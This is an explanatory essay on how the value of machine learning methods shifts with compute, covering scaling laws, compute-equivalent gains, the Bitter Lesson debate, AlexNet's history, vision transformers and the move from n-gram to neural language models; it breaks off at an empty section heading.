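# How the value of machine learning ideas changes with compute, and what that does to lessons from past research

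## How the value of a research result depends on compute

Machine learning researchers settle most questions by experiment. They train one model with an old method and another with a new one, then keep the method that scores better. Which method wins can depend on how much computing power is used. Neural networks lost many of these comparisons on the computers of their early decades and won on later ones. Other ideas helped small models but did little for large ones. Anyone who uses past results to decide which ideas to pursue next, whether a doctoral student or an AI system that trains on research records, is therefore relying on comparisons made when computing was scarcer.

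### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Each parameter (adjustable number) is used in about one multiplication and one addition for every token (word or fragment of a word) the model reads. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations as reading the token. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

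Loss measures how badly a model predicts data kept out of its training. For text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 3 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. No model gets to zero, because writers are partly unpredictable. Researchers call the lowest possible loss the irreducible loss, and any loss above that the reducible loss. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put the irreducible loss at 1.9 for the web text they used.

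Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, loss fell in proportion to C^-0.05, where C is compute. A fitted formula like this is called a scaling law. This one is a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same 11%. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss without a floor (a level below which loss cannot fall), though they noted that the line must flatten eventually. Gundlach and colleagues subtract the floor first and fit what remains.

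Compute has grown fast enough to move researchers far down such lines. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.1-fold growth a year (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6) from Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*. The estimate covers "notable" models from 2010 to May 2024, meaning those that were highly cited, record-setting, historically important or widely used. At that rate, compute doubles about every six months and grows a thousandfold in just under five years, roughly the length of a doctorate. For the largest training runs of their time, Epoch AI's estimates are 3 × 10^23 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in 2023, and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. Individual models can fall below the trend. For example, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably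 won't*.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A small reduction in loss can be equivalent to a large increase in compute. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, if a new method lowers loss by 5%, the old method would need 2.8 times the compute to do the same. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls this factor the compute-equivalent gain. It is the estimated training compute that a model without the technique would need to match a model with it, divided by the training compute the model with the technique actually used. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on some mathematics and factual questions. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those questions was more than 20.

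Each estimate of a technique's compute-equivalent gain applies to a particular task. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT's further training on human examples and preferences improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would, but gave no gain on many other language benchmarks. Each estimate also applies to a particular scale, because they calculated it at the model size used in the original experiment and left open how the gains change with training compute.

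Gundlach and colleagues replace the single number with a function of compute, f(C). The new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method's performance with compute C. If f(C) is 3, the new method needs a third as much compute; if it is 1, the two need the same amount; if it is 0.1, the new method needs ten times as much, so the old method is the better choice for a budget of C. Where one method levels off below the other's performance, no amount of compute closes the gap and f is undefined. The function also depends on which two methods are compared, so progress can look rapid against an old baseline when the same models show none against a recent one.

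For methods that follow power laws, f has a simple form. Suppose the old method's reducible loss is k·x^-p and the new one's is m·x^-q, with x for compute. Setting the losses equal and solving gives

f(x) = (k/m)^(1/q) · x^(1 − p/q).

The second factor determines how the gain changes with compute. When the slopes are equal (p = q), this factor drops out and the gain is constant. The method is then scale-invariant, so a test at any size shows the gain at every size. Gundlach and colleagues found that four refinements made to the transformer since 2017 were, as a group, very nearly scale-invariant and together gave about a 1.3-fold gain in their small models.

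If the new method has the steeper slope, its gain grows with compute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, puts transformers in this group, along with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. If the new method has the shallower slope, its gain shrinks and may drop below 1, meaning the method does harm. Forethought cites evidence that data filtering, the removal of poor text before training, helped at low compute, but that with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

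The formula does not fit methods with a threshold, which give little or no benefit below some scale and start to help above it. Reinforcement learning on language models plausibly behaves this way. It strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts, so a model that almost never succeeds offers almost nothing to strengthen. Forethought considers the evidence for this only suggestive. Methods with growing gains, shrinking gains or thresholds are all scale-dependent, meaning that a gain measured at one scale cannot be assumed to hold at others.

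### Two curves that cross

Let x be compute as a multiple of today's budget. Suppose method A has a reducible loss of x^-0.05 and method B has one of 1.2·x^-0.07. A's exponent is the one Kaplan and colleagues found. The two exponents differ by 0.02, a little less than the 0.026 that Gundlach and colleagues measured between transformers and an older recurrent design.

| Compute, x | Years away at 4.1× a year | Loss of A | Loss of B | B's gain, f(x) |
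|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.200 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 0.794 | 0.869 | 0.28 |
| 9,100 | 6.5 | 0.634 | 0.634 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.8 | 0.501 | 0.456 | 3.8 |

Today B looks hopeless. Its loss is 20% higher, and to match A it needs 1.2^(1/0.07), or about 13.5 times the compute. The curves meet where x^0.02 = 1.2, near x = 9,100. This is the crossing point, about six and a half years off if compute keeps growing at 4.1 times a year. At a million times today's compute, B does with one unit what A does with 3.8. (Davidson and colleagues' procedure starts from the new method's budget instead of the old one's, and would give 6.6 at the same x. The two conventions agree only when the gain is constant, so a published gain means little without its scale and its convention.)

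Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in frontier language models' training compute since 2020 at about 10,000-fold, which is slightly more than the factor of 9,100 that B needs to catch up with A. If a 2020 paper had compared A and B at that year's frontier, it would have reported that B lost, but B would be slightly ahead at today's frontier. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some real methods might also lower performance in small experiments but raise it in large ones.

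The researcher who wrote "B is worse" at x = 1 was right, and repeating the experiment a hundred times at x = 1 would only have made everybody surer. The statement becomes a poor guide later because it has been separated from the condition under which it was true. This is nonstationary feedback, meaning outcomes whose implications for future choices change because the conditions that produced them change. It differs from noise, which averages out with more data. Research judgement, the skill of predicting which ideas and experiments will prove valuable, is learned largely from such outcomes. Somebody who learned it carefully from a thousand results at x = 1 would confidently and wrongly reject B at x = 1,000,000. Discarding all old results would not solve the problem, because a gain that stays constant as compute grows is still valid however old the result is.

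### Sutton's argument and the main objection

The best-known version of this complaint is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He wrote that most AI research proceeds as if the available computation were constant, in which case building human knowledge into a program would be one of the only ways to improve it. But massively more computation becomes available within "a slightly longer time than a typical research project". Sutton argued that when researchers build in what they know, it always helps in the short term and is satisfying, but in the long run it plateaus and even gets in the way, partly because it complicates methods so that they make poorer use of added computation. In his account, the breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, search and learning at scale.

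Sutton draws his evidence from the history of several fields. In chess, a program that relied on deep search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s. In computer vision, networks that learn from images replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features. In the example's terms, built-in knowledge is curve A, which starts higher but rises slowly, and general methods are curve B.

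Sutton credits the falling price of computation, but that explains only part of the recent growth in compute. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49 times a year since 2023, while frontier training compute has grown 5 times a year since 2020. Most of the difference comes from higher spending. If budgets stayed flat and chips kept getting cheaper at this rate, B would need about 23 years to catch A. How long a research result holds therefore depends on how much developers are willing to spend, which is harder to extrapolate than the price of chips.

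The main objection to Sutton's argument is that the winning methods also rely heavily on human design. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this objection in *A Better Lesson*, published within about a week of Sutton's essay. He pointed out that image-recognition networks owe much of their success to convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position so the network doesn't have to relearn each object for every part of the image. People designed this feature, and learning it from data would take many orders of magnitude more compute. People also choose the architecture, the training procedure and the labels on the data, so Brooks argues that human ingenuity has only moved to other parts of the work. Sutton had already partly conceded this, since his essay lists convolution among the few notions that modern networks keep. In 2025 he also said that language models are a way of putting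 in a lot of human knowledge, and Rogers (2026) quotes him in making the same objection as Brooks.

The chess example also supports Sutton's argument less clearly than he suggests. The physicist Michael Nielsen notes that Deep Blue, the 1997 winner, examined about 200 million positions a second but evaluated them using about 8,000 features, many of them from expert knowledge. These were as specific as the value of a rook behind a pawn that could capture another pawn. Nielsen guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess from the rules alone, would have lost to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. Sutton claims that general methods "ultimately" win but doesn't say when, which a researcher needs to know when choosing a project.

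Building knowledge into a model does not always make its scaling curve shallow. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised models, describes scaling laws that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted to networks that predict the forces between atoms, and reports that designs which respect physical symmetries kept their advantage as scale grew. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) had already made the general point that performance depends on both compute and the right kind of structure. Some structure does become unnecessary at larger scale. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a model of 104 billion parameters needed a hand-designed reward before it would lay out and check its reasoning, while a model of a trillion parameters learned to do both without it. Two sizes are weak evidence for a trend, but the result fits the advice of the OpenAI researcher Hyung Won Chung, quoted in Martin (2025),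 to add the structure that current compute and data require and remove it later, when it becomes a bottleneck.

The objection seriously weakens Sutton's contrast between human knowledge and general methods, which is too coarse to sort ideas in advance. But his remark about constant computation still holds. It matters whenever two methods improve at different rates as compute grows, regardless of whose knowledge went into them.

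### Four questions for each case

A historical case becomes comparable with the example once four things are known:

1. What did researchers find at the old scale?
2. What did they infer from it?
3. What changed afterwards: compute, data or the surrounding methods?
4. Could the evidence of the time have foretold the change?

For A and B, the first three questions have short answers: B had a 20% higher loss at x = 1, people concluded that B was the worse method, and compute grew. The fourth takes longer to answer. A proxy experiment, which is a small run meant to predict a large one, would have shown B with a loss 32% higher than A's at a hundredth of today's compute. Anyone who compared that with the 20% at x = 1 could have seen that the gap was closing and extended the lines to the crossing point. The predicted date would have been uncertain, though. If B's true exponent were 0.08, the lines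 would cross after a 440-fold increase in compute, a little over four years away. If it were 0.06, they would cross after an 83-million-fold increase, which would take thirteen years. And if B had been a method with a threshold, both small runs could have fallen below it, and neither would have shown the gap closing.

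## Neural networks for images before and after 2012

Image recognition is the best-known case of a method overtaking its rivals once computers became powerful enough. In 1989 the computer scientist Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. They used backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards from the error in a network's output to find how much each connection contributed to it. They also built in convolution, the design feature that Brooks later cited against Sutton. The networks that took over computer vision after 2012 also used both. For most of the years in between, vision researchers preferred other methods for good reasons.

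### The digit reader and its rivals

LeCun's network was tiny, with 9,760 parameters. It learned from 7,291 greyscale images, each 16 pixels square. Training took 23 passes through the images and three days on a Sun workstation, after which the network misclassified 5% of the test digits. It needed about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions to classify one image. The whole training run, including parameter updates, took roughly 6 × 10^10 FLOP.

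Neural networks continued to do well at recognising digits, and in 2003 a convolutional network set a record of 0.40% errors on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. The plainer multilayer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, did less well. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) recall that more complex methods always seemed to beat it, and that research gradually shifted towards support vector machines. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its training problem has a single best solution that a computer can reliably find, whereas backpropagation can settle on a poor one. By 2008, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, many researchers had moved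 on to such mathematically elegant approaches.

Researchers had expected the most from networks with many layers, but these were the hardest to train. The correction signal fades exponentially as it passes back through the layers, so the layers nearest the image hardly learn. Labelled collections of photographs were also small, with only tens of thousands of images. A large network trained on so few examples overfits, meaning it memorises them and does badly on new ones. Experts could make up for the missing data with hand-designed features such as SIFT, which describes a patch of an image by the directions of its edges.

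On small datasets and slow processors, it was sensible to prefer support vector machines and hand-designed features. But according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), many researchers went further and mistakenly concluded that learning a deep network from random starting weights was too difficult, when nobody had yet tried it with a big network and plenty of labelled data. Some of the resistance had nothing to do with accuracy, so more compute could not overcome it. Around 2012 a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

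### What changed between 2009 and 2012

Manufacturers developed graphics processors (GPUs) for video games, which apply the same simple operation to many numbers at once. Neural networks need something similar. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used a GPU to train deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled images one layer at a time. The GPU was 12 to 72 times faster than a dual-core processor, with the greatest speed-up for the largest models. Training a model with 45 million parameters on a million examples took 29 minutes on the GPU and more than a day on the dual-core processor. Earlier applications in their survey had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, so GPUs helped most with networks of a size that hardly anyone had been training.

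Cireşan and colleagues then asked whether plain perceptrons had failed or just needed more training time. They used ordinary backpropagation and an old type of unit, with no convolution and no pretraining on unlabelled data. Their smallest network, with 1.3 million weights, misclassified 0.49% of MNIST's test digits. Their best, with 12.1 million, misclassified 0.35%, which beat every previously published result. Extra layers alone did not explain the result, since a network with nine hidden layers and 8.9 million weights misclassified 0.44%. To prevent overfitting, they deformed the training digits differently on every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

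The best network took 114.5 hours to train on a GPU, which sped up the main calculations 40-fold. An ordinary processor would have needed about six months. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that the processors of the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower still, so the same training would have taken at least ten years then.

Photographs also needed labels. A team led by Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, built ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million images in some 22,000 categories, labelled by online workers. Understanding AI reports that Li met a lot of scepticism while working on it. From 2010, an annual contest used a subset with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories.

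Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won the 2012 contest with the network now known as AlexNet. It had 60 million parameters in eight layers and trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection, and its error was 15.3%. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%. A single AlexNet trained only on the contest's images got about 18.2%.

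Several newer methods made a network of this size trainable:

- Rectified linear units (ReLUs) output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. In a smaller test network they reached a given training error six times faster than the older S-shaped units. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks without them.
- Dropout switches off a random half of the units in a layer at each training step, so no unit can rely on particular others. It roughly doubled the number of steps needed, but without it the network overfitted badly.
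- Random crops and mirror images multiplied the training examples.
- The starting weights were small random numbers, and in some layers a positive offset kept the ReLUs active early in training.

| Network | Parameters | Training images | Hardware and time | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's digit reader, 1989 | 9,760 | 7,291 | Sun workstation, 3 days | 6 × 10^10 FLOP |
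| Best perceptron of Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | 12.1 million | 60,000, deformed on each pass | one GTX 280, 4.8 days | 10^16 FLOP |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 60 million | 1.2 million | two GTX 580s, 5–6 days | 5 × 10^17 FLOP |

The compute figures are estimates based on network size and training time. All three groups waited three to six days for a result. In that time, AlexNet's two graphics cards did more than seven million times as much arithmetic as the Sun workstation.

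### Hinton's diagnosis

Geoffrey Hinton had worked on backpropagation since the 1980s. In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, he attributed the early networks' disappointing results to computers that were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small, and poor starting weights, which made the correction signals die out in deep networks. AlexNet had about 165 times as many training images as the 1989 network, which fits his figure for data well. Compute had increased by much more than his figure for speed.

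In a 2019 interview, transcribed on VoiceTube, Hinton said he had long blamed the failure of neural networks on supervised learning, which needs labelled data, and had thought they should learn from unlabelled data instead. He now said the problem had been "mainly a question of scale". His earlier diagnosis shaped his research. In an extract from the interview in New Savanna (2019), he describes a method he came up with in about 2005 for training deep networks without labels. AlexNet used no such pretraining, although Hinton and his co-authors still expected it to help. Even a leading believer in neural networks thus misread the cause of their failure for years, which was hard to identify because a wrong algorithm and one that needs a faster computer produce the same bad result.

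### Rebuilding the 1989 network

Hinton's account relies on hindsight, but part of it can be tested. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, rebuilt LeCun's digit reader to see how much 33 years of research would improve it. Karpathy told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that neural networks were "a niche little subject on the side" when he entered the field at Toronto.

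Training took about 90 seconds on a MacBook Air, roughly 3,000 times faster than in 1989. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank MNIST digits to the old size. The rebuilt network got 4.09% of its test digits wrong, compared with 5% for the original. He then added modern methods one after another.

| Version | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 7,291 | 4.09% |
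| With a modern loss function | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| And a modern optimiser, which sets the size of each correction | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| And copies of the images shifted by a pixel | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| And dropout with ReLUs | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods, more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| Modern methods, more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

Modern methods alone removed about 60% of the errors, reducing them from about 80 to about 30. They also made training almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly 12 days on the Sun workstation. That was slow but possible, so much of the improvement on this task did not require faster machines. Karpathy watched the test error while choosing his changes, which probably makes the result look a little better than it should, but not enough to explain so large a drop.

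Training on seven times more data removed a third of the errors without any new method, but it took more compute. Karpathy went through the larger set 100 times, which took about 30 times as many training steps as in 1989 and would have taken three months on the original Sun workstation. Finding the modern methods also took compute. Karpathy could try an idea in minutes, while LeCun's group would have waited days for each one, so researchers in 1989 could not have searched for dropout the way later ones did.

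Some of the methods also looked useless in a network as small as the original. Replacing the 1989 network's units with ReLUs brought no substantial gain, although AlexNet's designers considered ReLUs the most important feature of their network. A modern data-centre GPU also trained the 1989 network more slowly than the laptop did. A careful researcher who tested ReLUs and GPUs on this network, which has 9,760 parameters, would have had good evidence for abandoning both.

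Compute, then, directly explains perhaps less than half of the improvement on digits, but it was indispensable for photographs. AlexNet's training run would have taken about 60,000 years at the Sun workstation's speed, and no choice of loss function or starting weights could have made up for that difference in speed. The ImageNet dataset was just as necessary, and Krizhevsky and colleagues call it "the essential missing ingredient".

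From the evidence available before 2012, researchers could have predicted the direction of the change, but hardly its date. By 2010 the perceptron results showed error falling as networks grew. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the 2012 paper that introduced AlexNet, predicted that its results would improve if researchers simply waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets. By 2015 the error had fallen by a further factor of three, with the help of more layers and better techniques. A researcher in 1995 had much less evidence. Experiments on digits could show that more data helped, but not that the same approach would work on photographs, and there was no large labelled collection of photographs to test it on.

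### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) attributes the long delay largely to the hardware that happened to be available. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors fetch data from memory through a narrow channel, which slows the large matrix multiplications in neural networks. Most of the specialised AI machines of the 1980s and early 1990s were suited to logic programming, as were the field's main languages, LISP and Prolog. Neural networks finally got suitable hardware from graphics processors, which were developed for video games.

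Hooker argues that a processor's fit with an algorithm matters as well as the amount of compute. For *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2012), Ranzato, Monga and colleagues spent three days training a network on 16,000 CPU cores. Hooker notes that a year later another team handled the same task with four GPUs and two CPU cores.

The broader claim that hardware has often decided which ideas succeed is much harder to test. We know that hardware held neural networks back only because they eventually succeeded. An idea that failed in 1990 and never got the right hardware looks just like a bad idea. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her main recent example is capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on chips optimised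 for matrix multiplication. This shows that those chips put capsule networks at a disadvantage, but not that they would outperform convolutional networks on hardware that suited them. The same difficulty applies to the warning in *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) that hardware built for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, a rival way of generating text that might be better in the long run.

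AlexNet's history also only partly fits the argument, because even with a perfect neural-network chip, researchers in 1995 would still have lacked a million labelled photographs. Researchers can also influence which hardware gets built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to anticipate new machines and develop algorithms before the hardware is widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build it. Hooker argues persuasively that hardware delayed neural networks, but nobody knows how many other good ideas it is still holding back.

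### Vision transformers and the second reversal

By 2020 convolutional networks were the established method, and a newer one, the vision transformer, did worse on small datasets, as convolutional networks once had. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut images into square patches and fed them to a nearly standard transformer as if they were words. Vision transformers don't use convolution, so they have to learn from data almost everything that convolution builds in, including that nearby pixels are related.

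Vision transformers trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images scored a few percentage points below ResNets, the standard convolutional networks, of similar size. The larger transformers did worse than the smaller ones. Transformers did better than ResNets after training on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 303 million labelled images. Once adapted to ImageNet, the best transformer got 88.55% of its test images right, compared with 87.54% for a large ResNet. Training the transformer took 2,500 core-days on Google's TPU chips, compared with 9,900 for the ResNet.

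Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers and ResNets on random subsets of the JFT-300M image dataset. A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet with similar compute when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million. With plentiful data, transformers needed only a quarter to a half of the compute that ResNets needed for the same accuracy. The team concluded that large-scale training trumps inductive bias, the assumptions built into a design.

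The subset experiments were a good forecast of that contest, since ResNets levelled off sooner as the data grew. But they could not show how a better convolutional network would do. *CoAtNet* (2021) reports 89.2% accuracy for NFNet-F4+, a newer, purely convolutional design that also trained on JFT-300M. At about 1,860 core-days, it took less compute to train than the best of the original vision transformers and was more accurate. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reported that well-designed convolutional networks matched or beat transformers of similar size after pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet.

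Smith, Brock and colleagues then tested the NFNet family in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), using about as much compute as the strongest vision transformers had. They complained that many papers had compared vision transformers with weak convolutional networks, typically the original ResNet, and that the strongest transformers had trained with far more compute than any convolutional network. With about 4 billion training images, the NFNets' loss followed a power law, as it does for language models. Their largest network reached 90.3% on ImageNet after 110,000 TPU core-hours, and 90.4% with a change to the final stage of training. They estimated that, on the same chips, two leading transformers would take 120,000 and 130,000 core-hours to reach 90.2% and 90.3%, and a third would take 280,000 to reach 90.45%.

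Tuning or hardware could account for differences this small. Some of Smith and colleagues had helped design the NFNets, and the group estimated compute by eye from training speeds. They also used chips for which they had optimised their networks, which ran less well on other chips. Still, the result is evidence against the lesson many researchers had drawn in 2020, that convolution's built-in assumptions become a handicap at large scale. Much of the transformers' apparent advantage came from comparing them with an old design.

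As of late 2023, convolutional networks and transformers performed about equally well on image classification when they had similar compute and data. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can still be more practical, for instance when one model has to handle both images and text, because similar components work for both.

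## Language modelling from n-grams to GPT-3

In language, too, neural networks displaced a method that needed less compute, but the case for scaling them up was harder to judge in advance. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word in a sentence, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. For decades the standard design was the n-gram model, which predicts each word from only the previous n − 1 words, so a bigram model uses one word and a trigram model uses two. Researchers estimate these probabilities by counting how often sequences of words occur in a body of text.

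*An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1998) gives an example with three training sentences: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "She read a book by Cher". One sentence in three starts with "John". "Read" always follows "John", "a" follows "read" two times out of three, "book" follows "a" half the time, and the sentence ends after "book" half the time. A bigram model therefore gives "John read a book" a probability of 1/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 0.06.

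A model that uses only counts of word pairs gives "Cher read a book" a probability of zero, because "read" never follows "Cher" in the training text. A speech recogniser multiplies the probability of a sentence by how well it fits the sound, so it can never choose this sentence, however clear the recording. More text doesn't solve the problem. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word sequences, and the largest collection that Chen and Goodman used had 243 million words.

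### Smoothing and the size of the corpus

Smoothing methods take some probability away from sequences that occur in the training text and give it to those that don't. The simplest pretends that every word pair occurred once more than it did. In the example, "John read a book" then gets about 0.0001 and "Cher read a book" about 0.00003. This works poorly on real text, so researchers proposed many alternatives:

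- Jelinek–Mercer smoothing mixes the estimates from long and short sequences.
- Katz smoothing trusts large counts, reduces small ones, and uses the shorter sequence only when the longer one never occurred.
- Kneser–Ney smoothing also falls back on shorter sequences, but asks how many different words a word has followed. "Francisco" may be common, but it nearly always follows "San", so it is a poor guess after anything else.

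In 1987 Slava Katz compared his trigram model with the Jelinek–Mercer model by measuring their perplexity on 100 test sentences. Perplexity expresses loss as a number of choices, so a model with a perplexity of 100 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick from 100 equally likely words. Katz's model scored 88 and the Jelinek–Mercer model 89, and Katz concluded that his new method was at least as good.

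Chen and Goodman repeated the comparison with training sets of many sizes. For trigram models of news text, Jelinek–Mercer smoothing did better up to about 50,000 to 100,000 sentences, and Katz smoothing did better beyond that. They found that the ranking reversed because Katz smoothing is more accurate for sequences with large counts, which are more common in large corpora. Earlier studies had typically used a single training set size, so they could not have detected the reversal. But variants of Kneser–Ney smoothing came first at every size and on every corpus, so a researcher could have identified the best method from one small test.

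Three years later Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, asked how much the field's comparisons of classifiers depended on small corpora. The task was choosing between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so they could train on a billion words without labelling them by hand. This was a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem. They tested four learning algorithms, one of which looked only at the word before and the word after. All four were still improving at a billion words, with accuracy rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the corpus size. Going from a million words to a billion cut the error rate on "then" and "than" from 3.8% to 1.2%, and on "among" and "between" from 18% to 10%.

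Voting, a popular technique that combines the answers of several classifiers, lost its value as corpora grew. It beat the best single classifier on very small corpora, added little beyond a million words, and reduced accuracy on the largest ones. Voting works when classifiers make different mistakes. When one of a pair of classifiers was wrong, the other was right 26% of the time at a million words, but only 16% at a billion. Banko and Brill advised researchers to put more effort into building large annotated corpora and less into comparing methods on small ones. This advice was easiest to follow for tasks like theirs, where labels were free. When they added text labelled by the classifiers to the training data, accuracy rose at first and then declined.

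Brants, Popat and colleagues at Google took the argument much further in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), training n-gram models on up to 2 trillion tokens. Kneser–Ney smoothing required too much computation at that size, so they invented a substitute. They named it "stupid backoff" because at first they didn't believe anything so simple could work. It scores a word by dividing the number of times the whole sequence occurred by the number of times the preceding words occurred. If the sequence never occurred, it drops the earliest word and multiplies the score of the shorter sequence by 0.4. The scores don't add up to one, so they are not true probabilities.

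On the smallest corpus, of 13 million tokens, translations using stupid backoff scored 0.85 BLEU points lower than those using Kneser–Ney. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a 100-point scale. On the largest corpus tested with both methods, the gap was 0.24 points, which was not statistically significant. For 31 billion tokens, Kneser–Ney took two days on 400 machines and stupid backoff took eight hours.

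Stupid backoff was attractive in 2007 partly because computers were limited. *Estimating Large Language Models with KenLM* reports that about seven years later, one machine built a Kneser–Ney model, the more refined kind that Google had ruled out, from 975 billion tokens. Faster hardware and a more efficient algorithm had removed the main reason for choosing stupid backoff. Memory also affects which method works best. Chelba (2017), in *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data*, reports that Kneser–Ney models get worse very quickly when engineers prune them to less than a tenth of their size, as they may have to for a fast speech recogniser. So even within n-gram modelling, the best method depended on how much text, computing time and memory a team had.

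### Neural language models

Smoothed n-gram models treat words as unrelated symbols, so many examples of "the cat was walking" do not improve their predictions about "the dog was running". Yoshua Bengio and colleagues addressed this in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003) with a network that learns a list of numbers for each word and predicts the next word from the lists for the few words before it. Words used in similar ways end up with similar lists, so the network can give a sensible probability to a sequence that was not in its training data.

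On a corpus with 800,000 training words, the network, averaged with a trigram model, reached a perplexity of 252, compared with 312 for the best n-gram model. On 14 million words of news, the perplexities were 109 and 117, so the network's advantage fell from 19% to 7%. Training on the news text took three weeks on 40 processors and was so slow that it was stopped after five passes, so the result probably understated what the network could do. Someone who compared the two results in 2003 might still reasonably have concluded that the neural advantage shrinks as data grows.

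Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues found evidence of the opposite trend in *Recurrent neural network based language model* (2010). A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates an internal summary, so there is no fixed limit on how far back it can look. Adding one to a Kneser–Ney model lowered perplexity by 19% with 200,000 training words, 22% with a million and 29% with 6.4 million, though the network was also larger in the last case. Their most complex networks took several weeks to train, and they wrote that the only remaining advantage of n-grams was needing less computation.

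In 2016 Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google tested how well large recurrent networks could model language in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*. They used a standard benchmark of about 0.8 billion words, on which a Kneser–Ney model had a perplexity of 67.6 after three hours of training on 100 processors. Their best recurrent network had a perplexity of 30.0.

| Work | Training text | Training of the neural model | Neural perplexity | N-gram perplexity |
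|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2003 | 14 million words | 3 weeks, 40 processors | 109 | 117 |
| Mikolov and colleagues, 2010 | 6.4 million words | up to several weeks | 156 | 221 |
| Jozefowicz and colleagues, 2016 | 0.8 billion words | 3 weeks, 32 GPUs | 30.0 | 67.6 |

The three studies used different texts and vocabularies, so perplexities are comparable only within a row. The first two neural scores also come from mixtures with an n-gram model. Even so, the neural lead grew with data and compute. By 2010, a careful reader could have predicted from Mikolov's results at three corpus sizes that the lead would grow, though not by how much.

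### From component to general method

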